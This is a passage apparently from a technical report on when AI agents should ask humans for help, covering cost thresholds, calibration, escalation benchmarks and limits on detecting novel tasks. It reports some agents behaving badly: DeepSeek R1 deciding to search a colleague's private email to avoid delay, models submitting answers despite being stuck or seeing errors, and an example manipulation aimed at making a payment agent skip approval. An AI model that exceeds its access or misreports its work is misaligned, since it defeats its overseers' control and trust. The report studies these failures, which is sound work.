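Nobody had told the models how serious an error would be, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that took much larger risks, even though both come from the same developer. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold.

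The researchers also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Some of the error was not visible in the averages. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low on one set of loan cases and 27 points too high on one set of comments.

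DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the correct threshold. They counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

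Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples was more effective. In the examples, the model read the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected penalty for an error and compared it with the penalty for asking. After training, it chose correctly in almost every case, including on the film data, which it hadn't trained on.

Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact accuracy mattered most, it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. Training had taught it to apply the rule to a given p, but it couldn't supply p itself. A task history could provide p for a payment agent, though the experiment didn't test this.

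### Thinking longer

An agent can also spend more computing time on a task before deciding whether to act or ask. This is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a confusing invoice has an 85% chance of being matched correctly and an error costs $50. Extra reasoning costs $0.20 and raises the chance to 95%:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.15 × $50 | $7.50 |
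| Think longer, then act | $0.20 + 0.05 × $50 | $2.70 |
| Ask | $5 | $5.00 |

Thinking longer is the cheapest option here, though it still wouldn't settle the question of the changed bank account.

Levine and colleagues apply a similar trade-off to decisions that affect several people. They start from contractualism, the view that people should settle conflicts by terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement in full is slow, so they propose resource-rational contractualism, in which AI systems approximate the agreement with less demanding methods when those are good enough. Following an existing rule takes the least effort, simulating a negotiation between the people affected takes more, and bringing those people together takes the most.

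They measure an agreement x by multiplying the gains of everyone involved:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Each Δu is how much better off one person is than with no agreement. Gains of 5 and 4 give 20, while gains of 8 and 1 give only 8, so the product favours agreements that benefit everyone. The system should choose the method m that maximises

expected product of gains from m − cost of using m.

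Simulating a negotiation is therefore worthwhile if it is likely to find a sufficiently better agreement than the rule would. Levine and colleagues offer this as one possible formula and leave it to later work to measure how accurate each method is and how many resources it uses.

Their experiment tested a simpler version. They developed the instructions on 130 stories in which a stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to his absent neighbour's property. In an easy case, Hank would get $0.10 for pouring concrete down the drains. In a hard case, he would get $1 million for replacing one flower with a plastic one. The main test had 240 cases about AI agents, half easy and half hard. In one hard case, an assistant could win a $1 million grant by reading one file in an unreachable colleague's restricted folder. In the easy version, it would open confidential genetic data to save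 somebody 15 minutes on a footnote.

Four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) answered under four sets of instructions: give only a yes or no, follow rules, simulate a negotiation, or choose between rules and negotiation. Under the last set, the models were to follow a rule if the case was standard or the stakes were low, and to negotiate if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

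Following rules took few tokens and worked almost perfectly on easy cases but poorly on hard ones. Simulated negotiation was nearly perfect on both but used the most tokens. Letting the model choose gave results in between, and o4-mini, the smallest model, improved the most. The models could therefore use novelty and stakes to decide how much to reason, at least when both were obvious from the story.

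The models had no memory of earlier cases and used the text of each case to judge how unusual it was. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves by asking what would benefit everyone. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and follow it in every easy one, so a model could score perfectly by breaking rules whenever the benefit was large and the damage small.

It would be dangerous for a payment agent to let a simulated agreement override an approval rule. A thief might write that the finance director is on a plane, that a $5 million deal will collapse tonight, and that everyone would want the agent to skip the usual approval. One of the hard cases has the same structure: an assistant could search an absent colleague's private email archive to keep a project on schedule. DeepSeek R1 refused when it had to give a bare yes or no, which was scored as a mistake. When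 it simulated a negotiation, it considered escalating to management but chose to search the archive because escalating would cause delay. Many companies would prefer the refusal. For payments, the agent should ask a real person when the stakes are high.

### Noticing that information is missing

An agent may also fail to ask because it doesn't notice that it lacks information. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested this on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. In each task, they hid three to five pieces of information the agent needed. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Others had ambiguous requirements or contradictory instructions.

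The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague gave the missing information if a question targeted one of the gaps, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The models solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information at the start, and 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask.

Most gaps became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of them when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could see just the task description. An agent that decides from the request alone whether to ask would miss most gaps, so the payment agent should repeat the decision after it opens the invoice.

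Elfeki and colleagues scored the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about. An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, for a score of only 14.5%.

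The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually proceeded on a wrong assumption. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. It did this in 9 of the 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, but it had no way to ask questions in those runs.

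The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also earned a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. If we ignore that final reward, a question is worth asking when it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, since 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. A company could change this threshold by changing the penalty. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about software, which suggests that it learned something general about noticing gaps. Each test used only 30 tasks.

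Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The top score was about twice the 38.3% listed for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard's score for Opus 4.6 is well above the one in the original paper, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

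The software around the model also affects when it asks. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding agents. With standard settings, Codex using GPT-5.5 solved 7% and Claude Code using Opus 4.7 solved 3%, partly because some of these products discourage questions once the agent has started writing code. After the researchers tuned the instructions and added another way to ask, Codex's score rose to 53% and Claude Code's to 15%.

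Codex and Claude Code responded to different wording, so a company can't assume that instructions that worked with one agent will work with another. Telling Codex that it "MUST ask" raised the average number of questions it asked from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording raised Claude Code's average by only 0.9. Claude Code improved more when the researchers stopped it from using patterns in the existing code to guess the answers. Codex also often submitted work despite visible errors.

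Every HiL-Bench task requires the agent to ask questions, and the score counts every gap in the information equally. A good score therefore doesn't show that an agent recognises which tasks it can finish alone or which mistakes are serious. Anthropic's count of Claude's clarifying questions has the same limitation. HiL-Bench also gives the agent no saved answers to find in memory, whereas a payment agent could save the accountant's definition of an "urgent" invoice and never need to ask again.

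### Handing over midway

An agent that is struggling can pass the task to a stronger model before it finishes. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposed a rule for this in August. As the smaller model writes, software updates an estimate of its chance of success from signals such as how uncertain it is about each next word. It hands over when the estimate falls below

q − γ/L + remaining cost/L.

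Here q is the chance that the stronger model succeeds, γ is the cost of handing over, L is the cost of a wrong answer, and the remaining cost is what the smaller model would incur to finish. If the stronger model always succeeds and the smaller model has already finished, the formula becomes the basic rule, 1 − γ/L.

An agent using the formula hands over tasks too readily at the start because the formula leaves out what the agent would learn by continuing. In Shaikh's simulation, the agent handed over 62% of tasks after the first word and 68% in total. With a fuller version that allows for later evidence, it handed over 40% in total and got 96.0% right instead of 93.4%.

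Both versions depend on a good estimate of the chance of success. Shaikh proves that, when the agent uses the formula above, errors in the estimate add at most L times their average size to the expected cost. If a wrong answer costs $5,000 and the estimates are off by 0.1 on average, the errors could add as much as $500 to the expected cost of each decision. Confident mistakes do the most damage. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help less often.

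Shaikh also tested letting a 1.5-billion-parameter model hand tasks over midway to a 7-billion-parameter model, using 257 short programming tasks. The smaller model solved 62.3% alone and the larger one 80.9%. With a fixed threshold, the smaller model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. The pair generated slightly fewer tokens than the smaller model did alone, because the smaller model abandoned many failing attempts. Waiting until the end to decide gave about the same accuracy but took 41% more tokens than the smaller model alone. These token counts don't reflect the higher cost of the larger model's tokens.

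The results support two of the three predictions Shaikh published beforehand, that handing over midway would beat waiting and that the estimate would improve as the work went on. Shaikh didn't test the third, that the advantage would shrink as the estimates got worse. The programming test also didn't use the fuller version of the rule. AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end, so an early handover relies on weaker evidence. The smaller model attempted each task only once, so the signals may have identified hard tasks more than failing attempts.

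A stronger model won't always help. It failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller model had failed, and treating q as constant hides this. It also couldn't replace the phone call about the changed bank account.

### When people get too many questions

Shaikh's formula can also account for a human reviewer who makes mistakes. Suppose an accountant's review costs $5, an error costs $5,000, and the accountant's decision replaces the agent's. If the accountant is right 98% of the time, the agent should ask when p, its own chance of success, is below 0.98 − 0.001, or 0.979. If the accountant is tired and right only 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.899. An agent with a 95% chance of success should therefore ask the careful accountant but not the tired one. Too many requests can tire a careful accountant, so each unnecessary question may make the answers to necessary ones less reliable.

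Some questions also take more effort to answer than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) describes agents with interruption budgets and a measure of user attention that goes beyond counting questions. The measure includes a larger penalty for questions the agent could have avoided. A model gives the answer's likely usefulness a score v out of 10, and the penalty is 1 − v/10. Asking whether a supplier has really changed banks might score 9 and add 0.1, while asking for an invoice number already in the inbox might score 1 and add 0.9. To get the agent's overall score, the attention it used is multiplied by a weight for how much the user minds interruptions, then subtracted from its reward.

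The timing of a question also affects how disruptive it is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. The payment agent could save routine questions for one message at the end of the day, but it should ask about the changed account before it sends any money.

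With a fixed budget of review time, the agent should request reviews for the tasks where they would prevent the largest expected losses. Suppose the accountant has time for 20 five-minute reviews a day, and the twentieth most valuable one would prevent an expected loss of $40. The agent should then act as if each review cost $40, because a less valuable review would take the place of one worth that much. For a $5,000 error, this lowers the required p from 0.999 to 0.992. A $5 million transfer that arrives after the budget has run out should wait until the next day. If the twentieth review regularly prevents $40 of losses and costs $5 of staff time, the company should pay for more reviews.

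## Testing the estimates before relying on them

A company should test its agent's estimates on past work before using them to decide when the agent asks for help. It needs tasks whose novelty and stakes it already knows, which it can make from its own task history. The published benchmarks measure only related abilities, so they are more useful as designs to copy than as proof that an estimate works.

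### Making some tasks new

A company can make a task new to the agent by removing everything similar from its memory. If the payment agent's history includes 60 foreign payments, the company can rebuild the memory from the logs without them, then have the agent score foreign payments for novelty.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) has a useful notation for this. Tasks belong to K families, and the task at time t comes from the mixture

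P_t = w_{t,1} × D₁ + … + w_{t,K} × D_K

Each D is the distribution of tasks in one family, and the weights w add up to 1. To withhold foreign payments, the company sets that family's weight to 0 while the memory fills, then raises it for the test.

The company has to withhold all the foreign payments, because a single one left in memory could bring a nearest-neighbour novelty score close to zero for all the others. Rebuilding the memory without the 60 records is safer than deleting them from the existing memory, where a skill or a merged note may still contain lessons from them. The agent also shouldn't save the test tasks to memory, or only the first foreign payment would be new.

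The company should then score the same payments with the full memory. Their wording and difficulty haven't changed, so a good novelty score should be clearly higher without the family in memory than with it. An estimate that only measures difficulty would be the same both times.

Families can be narrow or broad. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, held out several kinds of web action when testing models that predict an action's risk. The right-hand column below adds a rough equivalent for payments:

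| What the test held out | Test actions | Equivalent for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions on known websites | 495 | Another invoice from a known supplier |
| New websites of a known type | 650 | An invoice from a new supplier |
| All social and entertainment websites | 1,669 | Payroll, if the agent has only paid suppliers |

A useful novelty score should rise from the top row to the bottom one.

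### Keeping later memories out

The payment agent learned on 9 June that somebody should phone before it pays into a changed account. If the company tested it on a payment from 2 June with that rule in memory, the agent would look better prepared than it was. The company could instead fill the memory with tasks from January to June, set the thresholds on July and August, and test on September to December. It should sort records by when the agent learned something, so a complaint that arrives in July about a June payment stays out of June's memory.

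Consolidation can also leak later information if it runs over the whole year's sessions at once. *SCLATE* (2026) describes software that puts the benchmark's events and the agent's on one simulated clock, so that a nightly consolidation can run at its proper time in the test and read only earlier sessions. The researchers also found that models differ widely in how they use the same memory, so a company should repeat its test when it changes the model.

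### Labelling the stakes

Raters should label an action by what it could lead to, even if nothing went wrong. Zheng and colleagues sorted 4,939 actions on 193 real websites into three risk levels. Safe actions have trivial effects, low-risk actions have minor effects that the user can reverse, and high-risk actions have significant or irreversible effects or may affect other people. Annotators could revise a label after seeing what an action did, and three professionals reviewed the results.

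Past staff decisions are not good enough to use as labels. For *RealICU* (2026), senior physicians reviewed 2,196 recorded intensive care actions in hindsight and rated 5.19% of them potentially harmful. When the risk depends on earlier steps, raters also need to see those steps, as they did for *LatentRiskBench* (2026).

Several people should label each case independently, and the company should measure their agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

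κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The correction matters a lot when serious cases are rare. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), people and a committee of three language models agreed on 24 of 30 runs, or 80%. But people had found five violations, and the committee found only one of those. It must also have flagged two runs that people had passed, since there were six disagreements. With five violations on one side and three on the other, chance agreement is

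(5/30 × 3/30) + (25/30 × 27/30) ≈ 0.767,

so κ is only about 0.14.

Even a high κ can hide disagreement about the worst cases. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) compared three model judges with a programmed severity scale. All three scored above 0.8 on a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses. But they rated the most serious attacks, in which an agent leaked data and then deleted it, two levels too low. A company should therefore report agreement on its highest level separately.

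Some disagreements have no right answer. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped eight of 251 sampled items because the situation was ambiguous or more than one label was defensible. That keeps unclear labels out of a benchmark, but an agent should probably ask about a payment that three accountants disagree on. The company could keep such cases and use the highest of the three ratings.

### Comparing with simple methods

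A new estimate should have to beat three cheap alternatives:

- No memory: the model sees the request and judges it without any history. If this works as well, the history adds nothing.
- Nearest neighbour: the distance to the closest stored task.
- Fixed rules: for example, the $10,000 limit and the hold on payments into unknown accounts.

The no-memory comparison should keep everything except memory the same. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared copies of an agent that kept their state with copies that started afresh on matched streams of machine-learning tasks. All five agents found strong solutions sooner when they kept their state, but their final solutions weren't consistently better. A company could therefore miss a real saving in time if it measured only final accuracy, or overstate the benefit if it measured only speed.

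### AgentCL: controlling what the agent can reuse

Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, arranged tasks into two kinds of stream. In a compositional stream, earlier tasks contain partial solutions, evidence or workflows that later ones can reuse. A naive stream doesn't guarantee this. The coding results below come from Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores:

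| Memory system | Naive stream | Compositional stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| MemProbe | 43.1% | 66.7% |
| ExpRAG | 39.6% | 62.5% |
| ReMem | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| DC-RS | 35.4% | 48.6% |
| LangMem | 39.6% | 44.4% |
| Mem0 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.5% | 39.6% |

The agent without memory scored the same on both streams, which suggests that they were equally hard. It beat all seven memory systems on the naive stream, but four of them beat it on the compositional stream, by up to 22 points. A test on loosely related tasks could therefore lead a company to reject a memory system that works well on recurring tasks.

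AgentCL also tests agents on held-out tasks after each stream, and Shu and colleagues often found that memory helped little on these tasks. AgentCL is therefore a good starting point for testing novelty scores. A useful score should be low for tasks that can reuse earlier solutions and higher for held-out tasks. Tasks in the naive stream are harder to label because they might share a method by accident.

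AgentCL's scores measure task success. They don't show whether an agent can recognize a new task and, like other accuracy scores, they don't measure stakes. The compositional stream contained reusable solutions, but Mem0 scored no better on it, perhaps because Mem0 hadn't kept the solutions or couldn't find them. If it hadn't kept them, a high novelty score would be correct for Mem0, even though the agent had done the earlier tasks. A tester should therefore check what is in the memory store as well as what was in the stream.

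### PATH-Bench: changing the order of experience

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, studied how an agent's earlier tasks affect its performance on one task that keeps returning. They used 120 coding tasks and 120 tasks that required several rounds of tool use. To find out which tasks help each other, they showed a model one task as an example and measured the change in its score on another:

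M_ij = score on task j after seeing task i − score on task j alone

They took the majority view of three models on whether each example helped, hurt or made no difference.

In the main test, the agent attempts the returning task, works through five helpful tasks, and attempts the returning task again. It then works through 100 more tasks, retrying the returning task after every 6 to 12. Of those 100 tasks, 70% are helpful in one condition and 70% are harmful in the other. The agent never stores its attempts at the returning task. Forgetting is the average amount by which later scores on the returning task fall short of the score after the five helpful tasks, with any improvement counted as zero. If that score is 80% and the next three are 70%, 85% and 60%, forgetting is (10 + 0 + 20)/3, or 10 points.

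Yang and colleagues ran 50 sequences per condition, five times each, with eight memory designs. These are some of the coding results, in percentage points of forgetting:

| Memory system | Mostly helpful history | Mostly harmful history |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour retrieval | 11.5 | 18.1 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 5.3 | 16.2 |
| AutoSkill | 7.0 | 7.9 |

All eight agents ended with lower scores after a mostly harmful history than after the five helpful tasks. Recent experience mattered most, and seven of the eight agents recovered when five helpful tasks followed five harmful ones. The effects were smaller on the tool-use tasks, where a harmful history wasn't consistently worse than a helpful one.

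These results show a weakness in nearest-neighbour novelty scores. The novelty score for the returning task could not rise as the history grew, yet the agent using nearest-neighbour retrieval lost about 14 points on that task after a mostly harmful history. PATH-Bench could therefore test whether an estimate of success falls when the agent's memory starts to harm its performance.

It would be a poor test of whether an agent can recognise new tasks, because it tracks the same task every time. Its labels also describe whether one task helps with another, not whether the two are similar. All its agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and failure has no consequences in any of its tasks.

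The order of tasks can also change which system looks best. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders, and one agent ranked first on average performance in one order and last in the other. A company can check for this by starting the test at several dates, such as just after the annual tax returns and in an ordinary month. Shuffling its records instead would let the system judge earlier tasks using memories from later ones.

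### Misses, false alarms and total cost

Sensitivity is the share of high-stakes actions that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of other actions that it lets through. Suppose both are 95%, and 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls. Out of 10,000 actions, the detector would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 80 irreversible actions | 76 | 4 |
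| 9,920 other actions | 496 | 9,424 |

Only 76 of the 572 alarms are correct, or about 13%. Catching all 80 irreversible actions would raise that share only to 14%, but raising specificity to 99.9% would bring it to 88%. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the detector is useful, because software that never flagged anything would be right 99.2% of the time, compared with 95% for this detector.

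A sensitivity of 95% may also be optimistic. The frontier models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2025 caught fewer than 60% of high-risk web actions, and a small model they trained for the job caught 76%. Newer models may do better.

Whether 13% is good enough depends on the costs:

total cost = alarms × cost of a review + missed actions × chance of error × loss

Suppose a review costs $5 and catches every error, and the agent gets 2% of irreversible actions wrong. The table compares the detector with an invented fixed rule that has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, again for 10,000 actions:

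| Method | Total cost if an error loses $2,000 | Total cost if an error loses $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $3,200 | $80,000 |
| Fixed rule | $1,455 | $16,815 |
| Detector | $3,020 | $6,860 |
| Always ask | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The fixed rule is cheapest when losses are small and the detector is cheapest when they are large, so a company should compare the two using its own costs. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) similarly counts both how often an agent acts when it should have asked and how often it asks when it should have acted. It also reports misses weighted by how irreversible the action is.

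An agent's calibration should be checked separately on new tasks. Suppose an agent predicts a 2% failure rate for every task. It fails on 19 of 950 familiar tasks (2%) and 10 of 50 new ones (20%). Its overall failure rate is 2.9%, so it looks nearly calibrated, but it underestimates the risk tenfold on new tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

### How many cases the test needs

By the calculation used earlier for failure rates, a detector has to catch 299 high-stakes actions without a miss before we can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. If 0.8% of actions are high-stakes, finding 299 takes a random sample of about 37,400 actions. If three raters each spend a minute on every action, labelling the sample would take 1,870 hours in total, about a year of full-time work for one person. If the detector missed one, the test would need 473 high-stakes actions,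 which takes a sample of about 59,000.

A company could settle for showing that the miss rate is below 5%. That takes 59 cases without a miss, or about 7,400 actions. Either calculation assumes the cases are independent. Three hundred copies of one fraudulent invoice, each with a different supplier name, would test little more than a single copy would.

### Adding rare cases

Most companies will have to search for high-stakes cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. *WebGuard*'s annotators looked for actions that change something on a website, and about 22% of the actions in the dataset are high-risk. At that rate, about 84% of the same 95% detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% in the earlier example. A company should therefore measure sensitivity on the collected cases and specificity on a random sample of ordinary work, then combine them using the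 real share of high-stakes actions.

How a company finds its cases can also bias the result. If it searches for large transfers and deletions, it will miss an email that commits it to three years of higher prices, and a detector that looks for the same things will seem better than it is. Labelling some of the actions the search didn't return would reveal part of this problem. But even if none of 3,000 such actions were high-stakes, 0.1% of the rest could still be, which is an eighth of the 0.8% base rate.

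Invented cases can cover dangers the company has never faced. An accountant could take a real invoice, change only the bank account, and test whether the estimated stakes rise. But people tend to write cases with a clear answer. *SteerBench-Work* uses scenarios in which the available evidence settles whether the action is safe, and three frontier models unanimously agreed on 95.3% of its labels. Real cases, such as an invoice with a new bank account, are often less clear, so a high score on invented cases could overstate how well the agent would do at work. The company should report results on invented and real cases separately. It could also record the estimates during the agent's normal work for a few months without acting on them, keep its existing approval rules in place, and have people label a random sample of the actions the estimates would have let through.

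## Why the estimates fail in open-ended work

A test on past tasks can't show how well the estimates will work on kinds of tasks that don't exist yet. That matters little in a narrow job like paying suppliers, where the company knows what it pays for, what each mistake could cost and which details to check. A domain is open-ended when nobody can specify in advance the kinds of task, their consequences and the right way to describe them. If the payment agent ran the company's whole finance office, it might face a supplier's bankruptcy one week and a new tax the next.

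Outdated records, failed searches and rare losses distort the estimates in any domain. The problems below are harder to fix because they get worse as the work becomes more varied.

### Similarity depends on the description

A novelty score requires a measure of similarity, and similarity depends on which properties count. In the 1960s, Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem, which, taken at face value, implies that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

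Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out the argument, including a simple version by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Treat every possible set of things as a property that its members share. Among n things, the number of sets that contain any chosen pair is

2^(n−2),

because each of the other n − 2 things can be either in the set or out of it. The number is the same for every pair. If similarity depends only on how many properties two things share, all pairs are equally similar.

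Take three tasks: the ordinary packaging invoice, the same invoice with a changed bank account, and the acquisition payment. Any two of them share two sets. One contains all three tasks, and the other contains only that pair:

| Pair | What only these two might share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice and changed account | The invoice names the packaging firm |
| Changed account and acquisition payment | The money goes to an account the agent has never used |
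| Ordinary invoice and acquisition payment | The real payee asked for the money (if the changed invoice is a fraud) |

The changed invoice is familiar if the agent describes payments by supplier, but new if it describes them by account, which groups the invoice with the acquisition payment. Counting shared properties gives no reason to prefer either description.

Blumson's solution is to give more weight to properties that are more natural or important. Suppose the changed invoice matches earlier ones in supplier, amount, purchase order and wording, but not in account. With equal weights, the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. If the account has a weight of 16 and the others have a weight of 1 each, the similarity falls to 4/20, or 0.2. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) instead gives more weight to properties that a shorter computer program can describe. That also breaks the tie, but it wouldn't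 help much here because "same supplier" and "same account" are about equally simple.

A company can choose good weights for payments because it knows how fraudsters redirect them. In open-ended work, the property that matters may be one nobody has thought to record. Suppose a firm under sanctions buys the packaging company. The next invoice matches the previous ones in every field, so its novelty is zero, but paying it could be illegal. No choice of weights would help unless the agent's records included each supplier's owner.

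Estimates of success depend on descriptions too. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) presents a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds. Roughly, something is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, 40 correct payments fit both "payments to this firm succeed" and "payments to this firm succeed until it changes banks". Laplace's rule gives 97.6% either way, so the agent needs other grounds for deciding whether that figure applies to payment 41.

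### Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires assumptions

Even with a good description, an agent has to learn to recognize unfamiliar tasks from examples of familiar ones alone. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can do it in every situation.

In a simplified version of their setting, a method sees n familiar examples and produces a rule for sorting later inputs. If a share α of those later inputs is unfamiliar, the rule's error is

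(1 − α) × share of familiar inputs misjudged + α × share of unfamiliar inputs misjudged.

Detection is learnable if, in every situation under consideration, the method's average error approaches that of the best available rule as n grows. If those situations include all possible distributions, detection isn't learnable unless every available rule gives the same answers.

The estimates fail when new kinds of cases look like familiar ones. Suppose honest and fraudulent requests to change a bank account look identical, and the agent has seen only honest ones. If 10% of later requests are fraudulent, the lowest possible error rate is 10%, which the agent gets by accepting them all. If 90% are fraudulent, it gets the same error rate by rejecting them all. The agent has seen the same examples in both cases, so it must use the same rule in both. Any rule's error rates in the two cases add up to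 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, however many honest requests the agent has seen.

Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. This result has three conditions:

- For every input, at least one available rule would call it unfamiliar.
- The rules have limited flexibility. Technically, they have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way.
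- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept as familiar.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) found that more flexible rules don't solve the problem. Without overlap, detection can still be unlearnable even if the method can use any rule and the number of examples it needs can vary by situation. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many descriptions of what is familiar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proved similar theorems for the measures researchers commonly use, so the result doesn't depend on an unusual way of scoring detectors.

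Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions, including these:

| Assumption | Where it might hold for payments |
|---|---|
| No overlap, a finite number of possible inputs, and rules flexible enough to separate them | Checking an account number against an approved list |
| A finite number of familiar distributions, each with one rule that works nearly as well as possible whatever unfamiliar inputs appear | Checking the payee's name, if every new kind of task involves a new payee |
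| A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Telling an acquisition payment from weekly invoices |

Under the last assumption, and with some technical conditions, Fang and colleagues show that nearest-neighbour detection works. Garov and Chaudhuri's method also results in nearest-neighbour detection. It accepts an input only if the input would be familiar in every situation that fits the examples. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than τ away from familiar ones, the method accepts everything within τ of a stored case, which is the simple novelty test used earlier.

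But the test is reliable only when its assumption holds, which is why it missed the changed account. Garov and Chaudhuri's fixed limit on the number of examples needed also depends on familiar inputs staying within a region of limited size. When an agent's work keeps expanding, that region has no obvious size limit.

These theorems mean that a company can't prove from familiar tasks alone that its agent will notice the next new kind of task. Conformal p-values don't remove this limit, because their guarantee doesn't cover misses. The theorems don't show that a detector will fail on next week's payments, however. Detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks, possibly because the benchmark data satisfy helpful assumptions.

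### New combinations of familiar steps

A task can be new even if the agent has done every step before. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) tested this with web tasks that combined familiar components, using 100 tasks for each number of components:

| Model | Three components | Eight components | Eight, if risks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 19% | 65% |
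| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 46% | 92% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that each component adds the same independent risk of failure. Actual success was far lower, so the agent's record on single components would have predicted it poorly. Both models are small and old by late 2026, and the paper's proposed method raised their scores on eight components to 61% and 88%. Still, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes the same pattern more widely, with agents often failing the whole task despite getting most individual tool calls right. One remedy is to practise combinations, and *CompoWorld* (2026) describes training tasks that recombine separate services, but no agent can practise every combination.

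Steps that look harmless can also do harm together, as when an agent reads the supplier list and then emails a customer. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia et al., 2026) proves that the rate of harmful tasks can be high even when the rate of harmful steps is low. If 100 tasks have 50 steps each, and 20 of the tasks leak data in one step each, then 20% of the tasks are harmful but only 0.4% of the steps are (20 of 5,000).

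Yu and colleagues tested this on 984 recorded runs from each of two models. They set one gate to limit the rate of harmful steps. The gate met that limit, but as many runs caused harm as with no gate at three of the four settings they highlight.

Their alternative counts harm over the whole run. A company replays n recorded tasks with different thresholds for stopping the agent, then picks the most permissive threshold for which

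(1 + tasks that cause harm before the gate stops them)/(n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

With 99 recorded tasks and a 5% limit, the gate can let at most four of those tasks cause harm. If new tasks are exchangeable with the recorded ones, the average rate of harmful tasks stays within the limit.

The gate also needs the right parts of the history. Suppose 20% of outgoing emails would leak data, and without that history the gate can't distinguish them from the rest. To keep leaks to 5% of tasks, it has to block at least 75% of the harmless emails (1 − 0.05/0.20).

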